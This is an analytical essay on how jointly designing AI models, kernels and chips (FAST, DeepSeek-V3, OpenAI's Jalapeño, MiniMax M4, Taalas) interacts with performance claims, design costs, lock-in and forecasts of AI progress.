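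These averages can't show an interaction, because they leave out the new chips running the old software. Zhang and colleagues also removed individual features from one of their designs, which provides some of the missing evidence.

The design, FAST-Large, suits EfficientNet-B7, a larger version of the image-recognition network that Lavin tested. The network uses only about 15% of the TPU v3's peak, partly because intermediate results travel to external memory and back. Fusion, a software change, keeps these results on the chip, which needs enough memory to hold them. FAST-Large therefore has 128 megabytes of shared on-chip memory, compared with the TPU's 16 megabytes per core. With fusion, the share of time FAST-Large spends waiting for external memory falls from 63% to 9%.

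Zhang and colleagues measured FAST-Large without fusion and, separately, with the smaller memory. They also found that the larger memory brought no speedup without fusion. If that holds for all three networks below, the chip performs about equally well with neither change and with the larger memory alone. The gains in performance per watt are then:

| Network | Larger memory alone | Fusion alone | Product | Both | Interaction |
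|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 (images) | 1x | 1.18x | 1.18x | 2.24x | +0.64 |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 1x | 1.26x | 1.26x | 1.70x | +0.29 |
| BERT (language, 1,024 tokens) | 1x | 1.16x | 1.16x | 2.28x | +0.67 |

The hardware and software changes reinforce each other. For BERT, an early language model from Google, the joint gain is almost twice the product of the separate gains. The true interaction may be slightly larger, because memory that brings no speedup still adds to the chip's rated power. A hardware team that tested the larger memory with the old software would have seen no benefit and might have dropped the idea, which is the trap that Milgrom and Roberts describe. Still, a factor of two is far below the 12.5 that Patel's example requires.

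FAST also found a second chip for EfficientNet-B7 that was as efficient as FAST-Large, with a quarter of the arithmetic capacity, only 8 megabytes of shared memory and no fusion. Because it has fewer arithmetic units to supply, it spends 21% of its time waiting for external memory, compared with 63% for FAST-Large before fusion. But it takes 265 milliseconds to return a result, compared with 11 for FAST-Large, so it wouldn't suit a service that needs quick answers.

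The search improved performance per watt most for networks that were poorly suited to the TPU v3. The gain averaged 6.4x for the EfficientNet family. For BERT it was 2.7x on long texts but only about 1.8x on short ones, which the TPU v3 already handled well. Across a set of five networks, designing a separate chip for each gave an average gain of 2.8x, only slightly more than the 2.4x from one chip designed for all five.

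These chips exist only in simulation. The simulator's timings for the TPU v3 were off by about 8% on average, and its accuracy is harder to judge for chips that haven't been built. The TPU v3 can also train models across thousands of chips, which the new designs cannot, so part of their advantage comes from leaving out that capability.

### Shaping a model to suit a chip

A model's designer can also adapt to an existing chip, which is much cheaper than making a new one. The simplest way is to choose matrix sizes that the chip handles well. Anthony, Hatef and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* that Nvidia's A100 uses its matrix units fully only when a matrix's dimensions are multiples of 64 (for 16-bit numbers). On the older V100, multiples of 8 are enough.

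The 2.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3 breaks the A100's rule. It divides vectors of 2,560 numbers among 32 attention heads, which work in parallel, so each head handles 80 numbers. Anthony and colleagues tested alternatives, including one with 40 heads that handle 64 numbers each. They found that small changes of this kind made the model train almost 20% faster. Across the models they tested, models with good shapes had up to 39% more throughput than models with poor shapes and about the same number of weights, with no loss of accuracy.

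The original shape already meets the V100's requirement because 80 is a multiple of 8, so the new shape should help much less on a V100 than on an A100.

The number of processors on a chip also affects speed. A GPU divides a large matrix multiplication into blocks and assigns them to its processors. The A100 has 108 processors, so it can run 108 blocks at once. A 109th block needs a second round that takes almost as long as the first, so adding less than 1% to the work nearly doubles the time.

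Many designers miss these gains, even though they have almost no drawbacks. Anthony and colleagues suggest that this happens because researchers copy the dimensions of published models to keep comparisons fair, and so repeat a poor choice until it becomes standard.

Gains of a similar size have come from fitting a large model to Huawei's Ascend chips, which are strong overall but relatively weak at vector operations. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that training throughput rose by 15–30% after engineers from China Telecom and Huawei adjusted the model's architecture to suit the chips and improved the training software. The article doesn't give the gain from each change separately.

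DeepSeek went further with its V3 model, which it designed around Nvidia's H800. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under US export controls, and its links between chips in a server are less than half as fast as the H100's. DeepSeek's engineers described their choices in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025).

Each of V3's expert layers has 256 experts to choose from, and each token uses eight of them. The experts sit on several servers, and the network between servers is slower than the links inside them. If the eight experts were on eight different servers, the model would send the token's data across the slow network eight times. V3 therefore picks each token's experts from at most four servers, and the faster links inside each server carry the data to the chosen experts.

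V3's attention method addresses a different bottleneck by saving memory capacity and bandwidth. To avoid repeating work, a language model keeps a record of earlier tokens, called the key-value cache, and attention reads it for every new token. V3 stores a compressed version that takes about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B.

DeepSeek also trained V3 mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, which the H800 performs at twice the 16-bit rate. But the chip's matrix units add up 8-bit products with too little precision for training. DeepSeek's kernels therefore move the running totals to more precise units after every 128 products. In tests on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

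The gain from 8-bit training needed all three layers: a chip with fast 8-bit units, kernels that correct their errors and a model that tolerates the remaining imprecision. The size of the joint gain is unknown because DeepSeek didn't compare V3 with a similar model designed without regard to the H800. Patel's remark that Google's TPUs run DeepSeek's models badly suggests that the fit between model and chip matters, but it isn't a measurement.

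### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI developed Jalapeño, a chip for inference only, with Broadcom. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), engineers designed the chip, memory, network and software together. They tried to keep data near the circuits that use it.

OpenAI compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems on SemiAnalysis's public benchmark. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output:

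| Jalapeño's advantage | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia system | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 |
| Highest throughput per kilowatt | 1.9x | 1.7x | 1.5x |
| Time to complete a request | 1.7x | 3.6x | 3.4x |
| Shortest time between tokens | 2.7x | 4.1x | 3.8x |
| Throughput per kilowatt at the Nvidia system's fastest speed | 54x | 104x | 56x |

The first two gains should not be multiplied, because an operator gets the highest throughput by serving many users at once and the fastest answers by serving few. The times for complete requests appear to come from serving few users. For DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño took 1.65 seconds, and 1,000 tokens at its minimum of 1.43 milliseconds each would account for 1.43 seconds of that.

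The hundredfold gain in the last row depends on the speed per user at which OpenAI compared the two systems. When the GB300 runs DeepSeek R1 as fast as it can for each user, 169 tokens a second, it handles 118 tokens a second per kilowatt, which is 1% of its maximum throughput per kilowatt. At the same speed, Jalapeño handles 12,258, or 62% of its maximum. The 104x gain is therefore the 1.7x advantage at full throughput multiplied by 62, because the GB300 is at its speed limit per user and Jalapeño isn't. A customer who needs that speed would get the whole gain, while one who is happy with slow answers would get 1.7x.

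Measuring throughput per kilowatt rather than per chip also affects the comparison. OpenAI used the chips' rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. By these figures, the GB300 handles about 1.2 times as many DeepSeek R1 tokens per chip as Jalapeño at full throughput. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* puts the GB300's lead per chip package at 20–25%. An operator who is short of chips rather than electricity would care more about throughput per chip than per kilowatt.

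OpenAI didn't compare Jalapeño with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system, as TNW's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* points out. SemiAnalysis made that comparison using results that Nvidia and CoreWeave published in July 2026. It found that Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt, even though only Rubin used multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding.

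These tests measure a new chip with new kernels, because OpenAI didn't design the three models to suit Jalapeño. The models weren't part of the original plan for the chip, and engineers took up to two months to make them run well on it, with help from OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI (2026) had said in June that the chip was meant for language models across the industry, and the good results on models from three companies support that. The results also suggest that a chip can beat Nvidia's without help from the model's designers.

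The results don't separate the chip's gain from the kernels' gain. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* notes that TSMC makes the chip on its 3-nanometre process, which is newer than the one Nvidia uses for Blackwell, so better transistors account for some of the gain. AI-written kernels also ran selected parts of GPT-OSS 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as kernels written by human experts. That speedup is large compared with a 1.9x lead, but OpenAI doesn't say what share of the running time those parts take.

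OpenAI says that Jalapeño's advantage was greater in internal tests on its own leading models. It gives no figures, and it attributes the difference to those models' size and demands, not to a design that suits the chip. A stronger test would run two equally good models, one designed for Jalapeño and one for Nvidia's chips, on both systems. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's Friar writes that progress in AI "compounds fastest when the entire system improves together". The published results can't confirm this, because the models stayed the same.

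### MiniMax's 55-fold gain

MiniMax released its M4 model on 3 December 2026. Three days later the company's founder, Yan Junjie, said M4's overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months. According to Chi and Xu, he said a shortage of computing power had led the team to redesign everything from the model's architecture to how it used hardware.

M4 has 2.74 trillion weights and uses 66 billion of them for each token. The main change concerns its key-value cache. For a long conversation, the cache can fill the fast memory next to the chip, known as HBM, and so limit how many users the chip can serve. In its technical account, MiniMax describes two changes:

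- A new attention method needs a quarter as much cache per token as the previous version and reads only the blocks that matter most. Yan said that about 0.2% of the data enters the calculation.
- A storage system called MFlashKV moves most of the cache to solid-state drives, which are far slower than HBM but hold much more. While the chip is working on one layer of the network, the system predicts which blocks a later layer will need and fetches them in advance.

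The storage system would be too slow to be useful without the new attention method. Suppose a long conversation has a 50-gigabyte cache, stored on drives that deliver 10 gigabytes a second. Ordinary attention reads the whole cache for every token, which would take five seconds. The new method reads only 0.2% of it, which would take 10 milliseconds, fast enough for 100 tokens a second. The model and the system that runs it therefore plausibly complement each other.

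The published gains don't account for 55x, though. MiniMax says M4 processes prompts at 4.48x the previous version's throughput and generates text at 8x. A request consists of these two phases, so its total gain must be between 4.48x and 8x. Even 8x leaves a factor of about seven unexplained. The fourfold saving in cache can't simply be counted on top of this, because it is probably one reason text generation became 8x faster. The rest might come from serving more users per chip once the cache is on drives, or Yan might have used a different baseline. Chi and Xu don't define "overall efficiency", so the 55x can't be checked.

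The two-month figure also understates how long the work took. *闫俊杰复盘MiniMax一年* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that MiniMax began designing M4 a year earlier and rebuilt about 80% of its infrastructure in that time. Efficiency could have jumped in two months if many of the changes prepared over that year came into use together at the end. Extrapolating from those two months alone would predict a further 55x gain every two months.

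Amir (2026), in *China's MiniMax open-sources its SSD-backed AI engine*, found that MiniMax's benchmarks support its claim that the SSD-backed engine matches the speed of a system that keeps the whole cache in HBM, but only at a load where the cache would still have fitted in HBM. The SSDs are most useful at higher loads, when the cache no longer fits.

MiniMax also reports that, at 100 tokens a second per user, M4 on Huawei's Ascend 950DT chip has three times the throughput per chip of Kimi K3.1, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on Nvidia's GB300. The 950DT has half the GB300's HBM capacity and 13% of its computing power. 中国宁波网's *全新模型发布 国产大模型迎来新突破* (2026) gives M4's throughput as 1,589 tokens a second per chip, which implies about 530 for Kimi.

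This comparison changes the model and the chip at once, and the two runs that would separate them are missing:

| | GB300 | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 | about 530 | not reported |
| M4 | not reported | 1,589 |

If M4 reached 4,000 tokens a second on the GB300, the model would account for a 7.5x gain, and moving it to Huawei's much weaker chip would cut its speed by a factor of 2.5. If it reached only 1,000, the model would account for 1.9x and the move would add another 1.6x, which would be striking evidence that the model and chip fit well together. Both cases give 3x overall. MiniMax credits the model's architecture, which makes the first case more likely. The two models may also differ in quality, so the 3x isn't strictly a speedup.

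### From one Nvidia system to the next

Nvidia develops its chips, the links between them and much of the software together, but it doesn't control most of the models its customers run. TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) describes a 50-fold increase over Hopper in what Nvidia calls AI factory output. The figure is the product of two gains: each user receives tokens 10 times as fast, and each megawatt produces 5 times as many tokens a second.

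If both gains hold at the same setting, a data centre with the same power supply produces 5 times as many tokens. Each user receives 10 times as many tokens a second, so the data centre serves half as many users at once. Multiplying the two gains gives 50x, but this isn't a speedup in the usual sense. Faster answers are valuable, but a forecaster who used 50x as the fall in the cost of a token would overstate that fall tenfold, even if power were the only cost.

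The hardware's share of the gain is also uncertain, because the software kept improving. TechBriefly cites SemiAnalysis tests in which throughput per GPU doubled at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026, after Nvidia updated its software. At those speeds, a comparison with Hopper in October would have shown half the gain, unless Hopper's software also improved.

A September 2025 result from the industry benchmark MLPerf comes closer to isolating the effect of the system around the chip, because it compares systems running the same model on the same generation of GPU. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut*, a GB200 system that links 72 Blackwell GPUs achieved nearly 50% more performance per GPU on Llama 3.1 405B than a Blackwell server with eight. But the larger system also ran prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs, which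 the smaller one did not.

When the phases are separated, one group of GPUs must pass each user's key-value cache to the other, so fast links probably make the method more useful. If so, the two changes reinforce each other. To test this, Nvidia would need to run the traditional method on the larger system and the new method on the smaller one.

### Chips that can run only one model

The start-up Taalas takes specialisation to its limit by building a model's weights into the chip. Each weight is part of the circuit that uses it, so the chip avoids fetching weights from memory, which is the main bottleneck when serving a single user.

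Taalas announced its first such chip in February 2026. It contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, and the company says it produces about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. A single H100 needs at least 1.2 milliseconds to read the model's weights in 4 bits, which limits it to about 830 tokens a second without speculative decoding. The Taalas chip's reported speed is about 20 times that limit. Taalas claims that, compared with the fastest rival system, its chip is almost 10 times as fast, costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power.

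Taalas stored the weights in a mixture of 3 and 6 bits and acknowledged that this somewhat reduced the model's quality. Some of the gain therefore comes from a smaller number format, which other chips could also use in part. The company didn't report how a chip with fixed 16-bit weights would perform, so the separate contributions of the format and the fixed circuits are unknown.

An owner can adjust the model's behaviour with a small set of additional weights and change the context length, but can't replace the model. That is a serious drawback while models are improving quickly. Lu cites a 280-fold fall in two years in the cost of a given level of quality, which is equivalent to a twentyfold fall in about 13 months. Some of that comes from cheaper hardware, so better models alone would take longer. Still, a buyer of a chip with a twentyfold cost advantage might find within a year or two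 that a newer model on an ordinary chip did the same work as cheaply. The drawback would matter less for a product that needs the same model for years, such as a voice-controlled appliance, or one that needs answers faster than any ordinary chip can give them.

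## What would it take to design model, kernels and chip together?

Taalas fits a chip to a single model, which then can't be replaced. Most companies need to keep running new models, so they have to fit the model, kernels and chip to each other while still being able to change each one. A hypothetical system illustrates how much they might gain and what their teams would have to agree on.

### A worked example

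Suppose a token takes 10 milliseconds: 6 to read weights from memory, 3 for arithmetic and 1 for communication between chips. These steps run one after another, and the model uses 8-bit numbers. Three teams each prepare an improvement:

- The chip team doubles the memory bandwidth and adds 4-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast as 8-bit. The current model can't use it.
- The model team cuts the model from 8 bits to 4 without losing quality. This halves the reading time, but the current chip still does the arithmetic at its 8-bit rate.
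- The kernel team overlaps reading with arithmetic, so that the two together take only as long as the slower one.

Each improvement alone cuts the time to 7 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.43x. The three gains multiply to 2.9x, but together they give 4x:

| Chip | Model | Kernels | Reading and arithmetic (ms) | With communication (ms) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 6 + 3 = 9 | 10 | 1x |
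| New | Old | Old | 3 + 3 = 6 | 7 | 1.43x |
| Old | New | Old | 3 + 3 = 6 | 7 | 1.43x |
| Old | Old | New | max(6, 3) = 6 | 7 | 1.43x |
| New | New | Old | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 | 4 | 2.5x |
| New | Old | New | max(3, 3) = 3 | 4 | 2.5x |
| Old | New | New | max(3, 3) = 3 | 4 | 2.5x |
| New | New | New | max(1.5, 1.5) = 1.5 | 2.5 | 4x |

The interaction is +0.32, so the joint gain is 1.37 times the product of the separate gains. This extra gain depends on the new chip's 4-bit arithmetic. If the chip only had more bandwidth, the arithmetic would still take 3 milliseconds and all three changes together would give a 2.5x speedup, so the gains would overlap.

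The teams can introduce their changes in any order, since each one helps. But they have to agree on the number format before the chip team finishes its design, because 4-bit arithmetic brings no benefit on the current model.

Communication now takes 1 of the remaining 2.5 milliseconds, so the total speedup can't exceed 10x, however fast reading and arithmetic become. To reach Patel's hundredfold gain, the teams would have to cut the total time per token to 0.1 milliseconds, so they would also have to make communication more than ten times as fast.

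### Testing a real system

Engineers could fill in the same table for a real system by running all eight combinations of old and new layers. Each run would need the same requests, answer quality and limit on response time. Running the original system, each change alone and all three changes together is enough to show whether the combined speedup exceeds the product of the separate speedups. The other three runs, which each change two layers, show which pairs are responsible.

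The measurements have to be precise. A random error of 5% in each measured time makes the calculated interaction uncertain by about 0.14, nearly half of the +0.32 in the example.

Poor tuning is a bigger danger because it makes layers look more complementary than they are. Suppose nobody had tuned the old model for the new chip, and it took 9 milliseconds instead of 7. The separate gains would then multiply to only 2.3x, and the same 4x speedup would appear to be 1.76 times their product.

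Companies rarely run this test, partly because tuning every combination is expensive. OpenAI writes that each new family of models on Jalapeño still needs its own kernels and optimisations. Some combinations may be impossible, since kernels that use instructions only the new chip has can't run on the old one. Customers also buy whole systems, so a company has little commercial reason to tune a combination it will never sell.

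Outsiders usually lack the access to do it themselves. SemiAnalysis watched some of Jalapeño's benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. The tests used single requests. SemiAnalysis warns that systems that do well on these may do worse on long, multi-turn conversations, which strain the cache more.

A smaller, more practical test would be to run the old and new models on the old and new chips, using the best kernels engineers could write for each pair. These four runs would show whether the model and the chip suit each other, but not what the kernels contribute. A company could also simulate all eight combinations of old and new model, kernels and chip before building the chip, while the design would still be easy to change.

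### From forecast to finished system

Chip architects start by forecasting which operations and number formats future models will use, how much memory those models will need and how much data the chips will exchange. They then compare designs in simulators and choose one.

Engineers then describe the circuits in RTL (register-transfer level) code, which specifies what each circuit computes in each clock cycle. They verify that the RTL behaves correctly. Software translates it into small standard circuits, and other tools place these on the chip and connect them. Long wires delay signals, so a design that looked good as RTL may turn out to be too slow. At tape-out, the engineers send the finished design to the manufacturer.

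Months of work remain after that. The manufacturer makes samples, engineers test them and correct any faults, and production begins. Programmers can start writing kernels on a simulator, but they need the real chip to finish tuning them. A laboratory can train or serve models on the chip at scale only after these steps.

Sequoia Capital estimates that designing a chip for the most advanced manufacturing processes takes 18 to 36 months. If new models appear every six months, three to six generations arrive in that time. OpenAI used o3-mini to help design the Jalapeño chip in early 2025, and by November 2026 it was testing GPT-6.2 Astra on chip design.

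Delays are also common. 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026) includes a translated paper from the start-up Architect Labs, which reports that only 14% of chip projects produce a working chip on the first manufacturing attempt and that 75% run late. The paper argues that designers add general-purpose features because they are uncertain about future models, and that they still lose efficiency when a new model is a poor fit for the finished chip.

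Some precautions are cheap, though. Suppose the 4-bit arithmetic in the worked example makes the chip 5% more expensive, and the extra bandwidth and better kernels are already in place. The feature cuts the time per token from 4 milliseconds to 2.5 if models move to 4 bits, and does nothing if they stay at 8. It lowers the expected cost per token if the chance that models will use it is above 13%. If it made the chip 40% more expensive, that chance would have to be at least 76%.

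A company that trains its own models can forecast better because it knows its own plans. OpenAI says its roadmap of future models informed the design of its Jalapeño chip. But Jalapeño isn't designed for training, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). OpenAI's model designers have to choose shapes and number formats that train well on Nvidia's chips and run well on Jalapeño.

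### Nine months or sixteen?

OpenAI says Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, possibly the fastest development of any advanced chip of its kind. SemiAnalysis gives a figure of about 16 months. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* argues that the nine-month pace, if it holds, matters more than the chip's performance.

The two figures probably describe the same project from different starting points. SemiAnalysis counts from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, which puts tape-out in about autumn 2025. The nine-month count would then start in early 2025, which is when OpenAI's engineers began using o3-mini in the design, according to *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, an article from the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网. The team presumably spent much of the first seven months recruiting, studying workloads and considering designs. But SemiAnalysis says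 design work was already under way in those months, so the nine-month figure may leave out some early decisions.

Neither figure covers the time until users benefit. The summary at the top of OpenAI's June 2026 announcement says "from design to production in nine months", but the text below it refers to tape-out. At the time, OpenAI had only engineering samples and planned to begin deployment by the end of 2026. The time from the first hires to the first deployment would therefore be about 30 months.

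Amdahl's law applies to this schedule too. If AI had cut the nine months to two weeks, the project would still have taken more than 21 months, a speedup of 1.4x. Shortening the project much further would require faster hiring, manufacturing, testing and programming.

### What AI contributes to chip design

OpenAI's *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026) describes circuits in Jalapeño that the company's models improved, and a collaboration with AMD. The models rewrote the RTL, whereas ordinary design software can simplify the logic within a given RTL description but has less freedom to reorganise the calculation.

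雷峰网 illustrates the difference with a circuit that adds 16 products. If the circuit adds them one after another, the last of the 15 additions has to wait for all the others. If it adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, it still does 15 additions, but the signal passes through only four layers of adders, so the answer is ready sooner.

One of Jalapeño's multipliers became about 15% smaller and now takes one clock cycle instead of two. Changes in timing like this are hard to check because the surrounding circuits may be designed to receive the result a cycle later. Engineers have to show that the new circuit gives the right results at the right times, even when another part of the chip pauses. OpenAI estimates that changes made by its models reduced the area of the standard circuits by about 13% in the vector units and about 10% in the matrix units.

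If each matrix unit took up a tenth less area, a designer could fit about 11% more units into the same space. In the worked example, this would cut the original system's arithmetic time from 3 milliseconds to 2.7 and make the token 1.03x faster. The saving in design time may be worth more. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* reports OpenAI's president as saying that the models found optimisations that would have taken human designers weeks.

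The AMD results are for a design that engineers had already refined for years. Ferreira (2026) reports the gain in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, where PPA stands for power, performance and area, which chip designers trade against one another. OpenAI says the two companies made about a year's progress in under five months, which would be at least 2.4 times the usual pace. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture, and has confirmed single-digit percentage gains on important parts of a future processor.

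雷峰网 points out that the 14% doesn't mean the finished GPU will be 14% faster. OpenAI hasn't said how the gain is split among power, speed and area, and sending a design for manufacture doesn't show how the chip will perform.

OpenAI also tested its models on two small processors. In one task, the models improved an existing design. In the other, they designed the processor from only a written specification. The scores combined estimated clock speed with the work done per cycle. Models generally did better when they started from the specification. This suggests that an existing design can limit improvement, though the specification task was also easier in some ways because the models could leave out some of the original processor's features. The test also allowed designs up to 16 times as large as the original and didn't check whether the wiring would slow them down.

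Architect Labs went further with Redwood, a chip for running AI models in robots and drones. 凤凰网 reports that two human architects wrote the specification and an AI system produced the rest, including the RTL, verification and kernels, in less than two weeks. When the architects changed the specification, the system could usually produce and check a new version within 48 hours.

Redwood's design also shows how a kernel can change a chip. It computes exponentials on its existing vector units with *FlashAttention-4*'s software method, which saves the chip area that dedicated circuits would need.

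Architect Labs projects that Redwood would have 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, and 3.4 times the performance per watt. Engineers ran a small version of the design at 250 MHz on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured, and calculated how the full design would perform on Samsung's 8-nanometre process. The Jetson uses a similar process, so better transistors don't explain the projected gain. No factory has made Redwood yet, and the design still has to pass through the stages where most projects run into trouble. Redwood runs existing models such as Llama and Qwen, so its designers fitted the kernels and chip to models they left unchanged.

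Ricursive wants to automate all of chip design, from architecture to physical layout, so that companies can order a chip without employing a design team. Its founders' main prior work is AlphaChip. According to Sequoia Capital, AlphaChip cut the time needed to arrange the large blocks on a chip from months to hours and helped design four generations of Google's TPU. If that step took three months of a 24-month project, removing it would make the project only 1.14x faster, so Ricursive needs to automate the other steps too. Sequoia's announcement describes designing chips in days as a goal and gives no results from Ricursive's own tools.

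### How many chips repay the cost

Sequoia Capital estimates that designing a chip costs an average of $200–250 million for a 7-nanometre process and $600–650 million for 3 nanometres. Whether a company can afford that depends mainly on how many chips it will use.

Suppose a company spends $625 million designing a 3-nanometre chip to replace GPUs that cost $30,000 each, the price Ho and colleagues gave for an H100. If each chip does the same work as a GPU for $9,000 less, the company would have to make about 70,000 to recover the design cost. If it makes only 10,000, the design adds $62,500 to the cost of each chip, more than twice the price of the GPU.

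For the largest companies, the design cost is small per chip. OpenAI and Broadcom plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of their systems by the end of 2029, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to design its own AI chips in new 10GW Broadcom partnership*. If each chip and its supporting equipment use 2 kilowatts, that is five million chips. Designing three generations at $625 million each would add about $375 per chip.

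Those savings depend on the company using that many chips. Broadcom reportedly asked Microsoft to guarantee it would buy 40% of the first Jalapeño chips (The Decoder, *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil Jalapeño, a custom chip built for LLM inference*).

AI could lower the number of chips needed to recover the cost of a design. Labour makes up roughly 50–70% of design costs, according to Sequoia. If AI halved the labour, the $625 million design would cost about $410–470 million, and the company in the example would break even after about 45,000 to 52,000 chips. That would help medium-sized buyers, but a company that needs a few thousand chips would still be better off buying GPUs.

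A delay can cost more than the design. Sequoia cites 2024 reports that a delay of several months to Nvidia's Blackwell chips could cost the company more than $10 billion in revenue, about 16 times the price of a 3-nanometre design. Rivals also improve in the meantime. If the energy efficiency of GPUs keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it has recently, a 1.6x advantage would disappear in about 22 months. Nvidia's newer Rubin systems were starting to ship in August 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, while OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño.

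### Lock-in

A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a chip for today's models has a reason to keep using similar models. Researchers do too, because they can only test new ideas on the chips they have. They may drop a new type of model that runs slowly on those chips, even if it would be much faster on a chip designed for it. Companies then don't build that chip, because nobody uses the model.

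Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, described this problem in her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery". She argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Neural networks are one of her main examples, since researchers had worked out many of the essential methods decades before GPUs made large networks practical. Hooker warned that more specialised chips would make it more expensive to explore unusual ideas.

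*All in on MatMul?* (Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg, 2025) makes a similar argument about matrix multiplication, which dominates both AI chips and AI research. It warns that relying solely on this operation could create a monoculture, and calls for the industry to invest in a wider range of computing methods.

One possible reply is that matrix multiplication has a physical advantage as well as a historical one. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices uses each number n times, so a chip can do a lot of arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory. Designers would want this property in any new operation, although the advantage largely disappears when a chip generates text for a single user.

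Transformers needed far fewer operations than LSTMs in Gundlach and colleagues' comparison, so their fit with GPUs doesn't fully explain their success. But the hardware lottery could have encouraged researchers to put more effort into scaling transformers.

A chip can also be specialised for inference without being tied to one kind of model. SemiAnalysis describes Jalapeño as a general inference chip and says reports that it was optimised for OpenAI's own models are wrong. AI-written kernels make it easier to try unfamiliar model designs on existing chips. The agent that Chen, Peng and colleagues tested wrote a fast kernel for one such design, Gated DeltaNet, in hours.

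Faster chip design could weaken lock-in further. If Ricursive or Architect Labs can make custom chips quick and cheap to design, a company will lose less when its models change, and researchers with an unusual idea might get a chip that suits it. So far, AI has mostly helped engineers design chips for the models that already dominate. Jalapeño and Redwood both have dedicated matrix units, and Architect Labs designed Redwood's for transformers.

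## How should forecasts of AI progress count stacked speedups?

A co-designed chip can take more than two years to reach users, and AI gets cheaper in the meantime anyway. A forecaster who expects a hundredfold gain from co-design therefore has to decide whether to count it on top of the usual rate of progress or as part of it.

### Where forecasts multiply

Effective compute grows with higher spending, better chips and better training methods. Suppose a laboratory doubles its training electricity every year. GPU energy efficiency has recently doubled every 2.7 years, which is 1.29x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an Epoch AI estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8x efficiency gain each year. Multiplying the three rates gives 7.3x a year, or about 390x in three years.

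The laboratory gains 1 doubling a year from spending, 0.37 from chips and 1.5 from training methods. Adding these up assumes that training methods would still contribute 1.5 if spending grew or chips improved at a different rate. They might not, since some methods help more in larger runs.

If a forecast wrongly assumes that speedups are independent, its error compounds over time. In Patel and Han's experiments with datasets and model recipes, the separate gains over six years multiplied to 44x, but the measured total was about 15x. If both rates continued for ten years, the multiplied gains would reach about 550x and the measured gains about 90x.

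Lu offers a simple model that avoids separate rates. He assumes that a laboratory uses the same amount of energy every year and that the efficiency of the whole stack doubles β times a year. After t years, the total computation is

C(t) = C₀ × (1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β ln 2))

where C₀ is the computation already done at the start, set equal to one year's work. With the exponent Lu uses for illustration, ten years give:

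| Efficiency doubles | Total computation | Share of removable error eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 11x | 14% |
| Every two years, roughly as in Moore's law | 90x | 25% |
| Every 16 months | 350x | 31% |

Lu treats an observed β as a property of the whole stack, so it already reflects any overlap between layers. A forecaster who estimates a rate for each layer and adds the rates assumes that the layers are independent.

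### A jump or a faster trend?

A one-time jump brings every later milestone closer by the same amount of time, so if the cost of a given quality falls 10x a year, a hundredfold jump makes each one arrive two years earlier. The gain from a faster trend starts small but keeps growing. If the annual fall increased from 10x to 20x, costs would be only 2x lower than under the old trend after one year, but 100x lower after 6.6 years.

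How much time a jump saves depends on the usual rate:

| Annual fall in cost | Time to gain 8x | Time to gain 100x |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 23 months | 4.2 years |
| 10x | 11 months | 2 years |
| 17x (280x in two years) | 9 months | 20 months |
| 60x | 6 months | 13 months |

Patel's example requires an extra factor of 12.5 from joint design, which equals about 13 months of progress at 10x a year, or 2.3 years at 3x a year.

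The 60x rate is the least certain. Patel gave it in a conversation with Sequoia Capital, as a rough figure for models of equivalent quality. Two years at that rate would cut the price of AI by a factor of 3,600, which is 13 times the fall that Lu cites from the AI Index. The AI Index figure covers only the price of matching GPT-3.5's score on a test of general knowledge, from late 2022 to late 2024. Prices may have fallen faster since then, or for better models.

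The lowest rate comes from "Price of Progress", a study of inference prices by Gundlach and colleagues (2025). According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, they looked only at open models, to control for competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. They estimated that algorithms alone improved efficiency about 3x a year. Over two years that would be 9x, which leaves a factor of about 31 to explain in the AI Index's 280x. Cheaper chips probably explain only a small part of that factor. The rest could come from companies accepting lower profits, or from the AI Index choosing a kind of task whose price fell unusually fast.

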